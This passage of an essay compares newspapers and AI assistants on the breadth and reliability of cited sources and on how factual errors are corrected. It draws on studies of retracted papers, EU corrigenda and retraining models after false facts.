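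He also worries about democracies, since a European model built for sovereignty would embed its own assumptions. This part of the argument is weaker, because a national model with published rules and a free press to criticise it differs greatly from one that a censor supervises, and comparing several independent models could reveal their mistakes. NewsGuard's results also suggest that fragmentation can happen without national models. Mistral's chatbot gave opposite answers about the petition depending on the language, though no government had asked for this.

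Asmolov proposes that AI show how different sides see contested events instead of giving a single verdict. The answer would separate verifiable facts from disputed interpretations and from the assumptions behind them. He accepts that this is untested. It risks false balance, which already happens when a chatbot lists a Pravda fabrication among "conflicting reports". Separating facts from interpretations would prevent that only if the system classified the claim correctly. Someone would still have to check, for example, whether a strike killed a Danish pilot, which is a question of verifiable fact.

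### Sources a reader would never have found

The argument that assistants widen people's reading is that most people read few sources to begin with. The audits compare an assistant with the whole public's visits to news sites, but no individual reads like the whole public. Somebody who gets all their news from one newspaper has an HHI of 10,000, the maximum, and an assistant that cites four outlets would add at least three. None of these audits followed individual readers to see whether that happens.

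Assistants also cite many sources besides news. In Yang's data, 366,087 citations led to 83,533 websites, and only 9% were to news outlets. In IPPR's test, government websites made up 23% of the sources. For a question about flood water or a benefit rate, the agency's own page is often a better source than a newspaper. At its best, an assistant can find sources like the Turkish debunking that a chatbot found for Caulfield. Carragher found that using several assistants gives a reader noticeably more variety than using one.

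This advantage is smaller than the number of links suggests. Few people open the links, so they mostly see the assistant's own text, which may not name the source. Translation can also work against local sources, as in the Hindi results, where English sources displaced them. And people don't seem to reward variety. When Yang compared pairs of answers that both cited news, length predicted which answer users preferred, but the political leaning and quality of the outlets did not. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has little commercial reason to look for better or more varied sources.

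### Breadth against reliability

A longer list of sources is not always better. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) gave four assistants 100 claims from fact-checkers' files, each phrased in six ways. They rated the cited sites mainly with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that grades outlets. The table shows their results beside Yang's, which used different ratings.

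| Study | Assistant | Different sites cited | Share of rated citations to reliable sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang (news sites only) | OpenAI's models | 707 | 96.2% |
| | Google's models | 881 | 92.2% |
| | Perplexity's models | 1,430 | 89.7% |
| Vykopal and colleagues (all sites) | Perplexity | 754 | 86.3% |
| | Qwen Chat | 1,130 | 80.0% |
| | GPT-4o | 1,863 | 75.2% |
| | GPT-5 | 2,425 | 71.4% |

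In both studies, the assistant that cited fewer sites cited more reliable ones. Perplexity cited the most sites in one study and the fewest in the other, so the pattern doesn't come from a single company's habits. In the second study, most citations that weren't to reliable sites were to sites of mixed quality, such as social media. Clearly unreliable sites made up only 2.0% of GPT-5's sources and 0.7% of Perplexity's, but a longer list of sources has more chances to include a bad one. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per answer and Perplexity six, and 15% of GPT-5's conversations included a disinformation site, compared with 3.5% of Perplexity's.

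The trade-off isn't fixed. When GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, the reliable share of its sources rose from 69.8% to 85.8%, and the unreliable share fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. The ratings also somewhat favour narrow source lists, because raters concentrate on large outlets. More than a quarter of the news outlets in Yang's data had no quality rating, and neither study gives an assistant credit for citing a good but unrated local paper.

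Reuters and the Associated Press, news agencies whose reports other outlets reprint, supplied 35% of OpenAI's news citations. Citing an agency once is better for verification than citing ten newspapers that carry its copy, although the ten would score higher on every diversity measure. When the agency is wrong, every answer that relies on it is wrong too.

Using a wide range of sources matters most when a small outlet has evidence that nobody else has. After the flood, the local reporter who found brown water in two streets may have published the only account besides the official notice. An assistant that accepted only highly rated outlets would leave that report out. To use it properly, the assistant would have to search widely, work out who had looked at the water, and say that the reporter and the water company disagree.

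## How errors are corrected

The local reporter who found brown water in two streets can make mistakes too. Suppose she misread the date on a document and wrote that the waterworks manager waited two days before warning residents, when he had warned them the same afternoon. People who want newsrooms to verify claims count public correction among a newspaper's main advantages. Those who favour assistants reply that an AI company can fix a mistake faster, and for everyone at once.

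### The claim in a newspaper

The manager reads the story and writes to the editor, who asks the reporter for her notes and the document. Many newsrooms have rules about what should happen next. The American Press Institute quotes the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s policy, which treats ignoring a reported error as "unprofessional conduct and a breach of duty". If the editor agrees with the complaint, the paper prints a correction and amends the online story, usually with a note explaining the change. If the editor refuses, the manager can complain to IPSO, provided the paper is a British member.

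Someone who read the original story and never saw the correction will still believe the false version. But rival papers, the manager's employer and anyone who looks up the story later can find the correction. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had invented. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) admitted "a serious failure of our standards" and said a review of recent work had found no other cases.

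Newspapers correct very few of their mistakes. Scott Maier, whose 2005 survey found errors in 61% of local stories, also studied how ten American dailies handled their errors. He again asked a main source for each story to check it. He sent out 3,600 stories, and about 69% of the sources replied. Slate reports that they found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they checked. The papers corrected 23 of the 1,220 stories (1.9%), and no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its stories with errors.

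Of the sources, 130 said they had asked for a correction, but only four corrections resulted. Many others never complain. According to WNYC Studios' *Newspaper errors*, when Maier surveyed sources of the *News & Observer* in North Carolina, only about 1% of the 262 who had found mistakes told the paper.

Journalists have a more optimistic view. Maier (2009), in *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting*, cites surveys in which most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error. That year the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few dating from 2004. A New Hampshire journalist quoted in the Concord Monitor (2025) said that corrections at her paper were "minimal" and that she couldn't think of a recent one. Her paper may be very careful, but Maier's results suggest that a paper can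 also print few corrections because few people complain.

The 1.9% figure probably makes newspapers look a little worse than they were. Maier accepted the sources' judgment of what was wrong, and most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title. The data are also about twenty years old. Still, a fair comparison should compare AI companies with newspapers that left most of their errors uncorrected.

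### The same claim in an assistant

Suppose a resident asks an assistant who was to blame for the late warning, and it repeats the reporter's mistake. The manager can't see that answer, and if he asks the same question he may get a different one.

The resident could press a feedback button. Google warns in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and asks users to send feedback when something looks wrong. The company receives the complaint, but other readers of the same summary don't see it.

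Because the claim is about a person, the manager can also make a formal request. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* requires him to supply links to the chats that mention him, his reasons and proof of identity. He wasn't part of the conversation, so he would have to get a link from the resident or get ChatGPT to repeat the claim. OpenAI then judges accuracy from what he sends, because it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", whereas an editor could ask the reporter for the document.

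If OpenAI agrees, it stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. The procedure does not include a public correction or a message to the resident, who still believes that the manager waited two days.

The companies mostly promise to try to correct errors, without guaranteeing success. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, tells people not to rely on the accuracy of its models' output and says the company will consider correction requests in light of the law and its models' "technical capabilities." Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* promises a reasonable effort but warns that correction may not always be possible. A clause from xAI's policy, reproduced by ConductAtlas, is nearly identical. Google lets people with rights under certain privacy laws ask it to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses.

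The technical excuse for not correcting errors has some basis. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* reports that when noyb's first complainant asked OpenAI to fix his date of birth, the company said it could not do so without affecting its ability to filter out all information about him. Such a filter also removes true statements.

Somebody who gets a false answer about whether the water is safe has the feedback button and little else.

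No AI company appears to publish a figure comparable to Maier's. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) reports that the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, met 98.6% of them at least in part, and responded in under 72 hours on average. But these were probably mostly users changing their own details, since the example it gives of a reason for refusal is that OpenAI couldn't verify the account.

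### Where the error sits

A company that accepts a complaint still has to find the cause of the error. The same false sentence about the manager could have five different causes, and each needs a different repair. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Where the error sits | How it happened | What fixes it | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A false web page | The newspaper misread the date | The publisher amends the page, and the system fetches it again | Hours or days after the publisher acts |
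| The choice of pages | The system read an old copy on another site | The company changes its search, or stops answering that question | Days or weeks |
| The wording of the answer | "The paper alleges" became "the manager waited" | Asking again, for one user; new instructions or training, for everyone | Seconds for one user; weeks or months for everyone |
| What the model learned | The model answered from training data without searching | Retraining, or supplying the correction with each question | Months to retrain |
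| A saved memory or document | The resident pasted the answer into a letter to the council | The user deletes or rewrites it | Until the user finds out |

The companies' replies to NPR's test give some idea of current practice. Microsoft switched off the summaries that had failed, and Google said it had already updated some of the responses. Huo reports that DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag answers and fixes them "continuously". The researchers collected their data in mid-July and NPR published at the end of August, so Microsoft and Google acted within about six weeks.

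Switching off a summary is quick, but it doesn't correct the error. The next person to ask gets a list of links, which may include the false story. Huo does not report whether a reworded question still produced a bad summary. In their replies, none of the companies mentioned the people who had already read a bad summary.

Google has used the same kind of repair before. After AI Overviews gave some notoriously bad answers in May 2024, Google limited when they appeared and took action against summaries that broke its content policies. Google's document *AI Overviews* reports such violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with a summary. That figure counts harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited material, so it might not include a factual mistake about a waterworks manager.

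Errors that a user has saved are the hardest for anyone else to correct. OpenAI says it removes deleted memories from its systems within 30 days, but the user has to know that a memory is wrong before deleting it. Google warns that Gemini may take days to reflect changes to an email or photo in a connected app.

### Retracted papers and amended laws

Science and law are good places to test whether corrections reach AI systems, because journals and governments publish formal lists of corrections. A retraction withdraws a paper from the scientific record, usually because of serious errors or misconduct.

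Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention, so there was a good chance the models' training data covered the retractions. The models identified only 12% to 18% of the papers as retracted, and their explanations for these were often wrong. They often answered that nothing in the abstract mentioned a retraction, but most retracted papers' abstracts don't mention it.

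Web access helps, but it hasn't been enough. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The best, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools built for researchers did not do this for any paper. One of them, SciSpace, included a retracted paper without warning in its overviews of eight of the 15 topics. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" but not "retracted" counted as wrong, and the tools tested are now more than a year old.

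In an earlier test by *MIT Technology Review*, the research tool Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers. A company representative, quoted by beSpacific, explained that "we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine". Retraction data is easy to get, so part of the problem was that nobody had connected it to the search engine.

The European Union sometimes publishes an act with a mistake and later issues a corrigendum, a notice of what the text should have said. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) looked for 2,082 such mistakes in a public dataset of EU law used to train models, and found 1,989 (95.5%) still uncorrected. For example, the French version of one directive required employers to keep certain records for "at least one year", when the correct period was two years.

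Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on a correction. The models mostly gave neither version. When they gave one, it was the mistaken version 45% of the time. Only one of the 295 answers was some form of "I don't know". When he showed them both versions side by side without labels, they did little better than chance, and the larger models mostly picked whichever text came second. When he labelled one text as the original and the other as the corrigendum, with dates, the four larger models chose the corrected text 99% to 100% of the time.

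The labelled test was easy because the prompt identified the correction. Gracia also relied on a single AI model for nearly all the reading and judging, and he co-founded a company that sells knowledge tools. But the jump from about half to nearly all is too large for those problems to explain. The models usually lacked the correction, but could use it when they had it.

Gracia also points out that the mistaken text is the original official text, which remains online, so a reader who follows the link will find that the page matches the assistant's answer.

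For news, Full Fact's before-and-after questions showed that a new article can change an assistant's answer. It is harder to test whether answers reflect a newspaper's unannounced changes to an old article.

### Correcting what a model has learned

If a model learned a false claim in training, a company can retrain the model on the truth. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested whether that works, using a game called Guess the Capital. The researchers first trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In the game, a simple program tried to find a country's capital among eight city cards. It asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities, and picked the card that best fitted the answers. The model never saw the cards, so a wrong pick could come only from the model's answers.

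Tian and Rizoiu then trained the models on true statements. The corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, so anyone who only asked for the capital would have concluded that the correction had worked. But in the game, they led the program to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random (12.5%). Models that got the same extra training but had never learned the false statements led it to the right card 88.4% of the time.

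The corrected models could state the fact again but couldn't use it. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. The program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the models were no longer acting on the falsehood.

This result comes from one model and three runs, and the size of the loss varied a lot between them. The loss also depended on how the false statements were introduced. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing the true ones, the corrected models scored 82.7%, close to the 88.8% they had scored before correction. On the web, a false story usually circulates alongside true ones, so the damage in practice may be smaller. In one experiment, though, the falsehood did not fade with further training on unrelated facts, and the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

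The researchers found a similar problem with a real rumour. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of those gave the figure 183. A company that searched its model's answers for that figure would have missed the other eight. After a repair, a company should test related questions as well as the one in the complaint.

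### The case for the assistant

Defenders of AI assistants have a strong argument that errors are easier to correct in assistants than in newspapers. A newspaper can't change the copies it has sold, and people who read a false story often never see the correction. An AI company can change one setting and alter every later answer, in every language. If the error came from a web page, a single published check may be enough, as it was for the fake Ryanair window. Even a slow AI company would probably do better than four corrections for 130 requests.

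This is right about people who ask later, and they matter a great deal when a false claim keeps coming back. It is weaker for breaking news, where most people ask early. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the waterworks manager, 600 on the first day, 250 on the second and 150 after that. A repair at the end of the first day protects 400, and one at the end of the second protects 150. The newspaper's correction may reach few of its readers, but some of those it reaches will have read the original.

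When an AI system's error is fixed privately, outsiders can't judge the fix. A newspaper's correction states what was wrong, so readers can object if the correction is bad.

### Proposals and their costs

The most obvious remedy is a public log in which a company records each significant error, its cause and the date it was fixed. Outsiders already keep a similar log, the AI Incident Database, whose entries include *MIT Technology Review*'s report on retracted papers, but they know only about publicised errors. A company that kept its own log would have to avoid repeating false claims about named people, and its lawyers would worry about giving evidence to plaintiffs.

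An AI company that invited complaints and published the results in a log would also look worse than a rival that did neither. The *New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributed the increase to the paper inviting complaints by email and a free phone line, which seems more likely than a ninefold rise in mistakes. A log would therefore work best if regulators required one from every large company.

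A cheaper option would be a correction feed. Whenever a publisher amended a story, it would send out a short machine-readable notice with the old statement, the new one and the date. Science is close to having this already, since Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, distributes retraction data. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes using that data to score AI systems, by dividing the number of retracted papers cited as support without a warning by the number of supporting citations and subtracting the result from 1. An answer with 20 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Testers could score answers that rely on corrected news stories in the same way.

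Feeds can carry only the corrections that publishers make, and Maier found that publishers make few. Feeds would also need protection against abuse, because a state-run outlet could use "corrections" to rewrite history. Publishers that AI companies don't pay would be doing more unpaid work for those companies.

A right of reply would help where the company can't tell who is right. French law has long let people named in a newspaper have their response printed. An assistant could likewise add that the manager denies the claim and says he warned residents the same afternoon. This would fit OpenAI's position that it can't investigate disputed facts. However, a convicted fraudster could attach a denial to every answer about them, and the company would have to keep identity documents and statements from everyone who replied. Some people would not want it to hold such sensitive records about them.

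Telling people who have already received a false answer would do the most good but intrude most on privacy. To find them, the AI company would have to search private conversations for the false claim. It could avoid reading the conversations by recording which web pages each answer used, then alerting everyone whose answer relied on a page that the publisher later corrected. That record would still reveal a lot about a person's health or politics.

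Existing privacy protections also make errors harder to correct. Google disconnects Gemini chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, so a reviewer who spots a false answer can't see who received it. Google also keeps temporary chats for only 72 hours.

Frequent alerts would soon annoy people. If publishers later corrected 1% of the 65 factual claims a person gets from an assistant each day, that person would receive four or five notices a week, mostly about trivial things. A company could limit alerts to serious matters such as health, elections and accusations against named people. It could also put the notice in the old conversation instead of sending an email. The resident would see it on returning to the chat, but the council would still have the letter.
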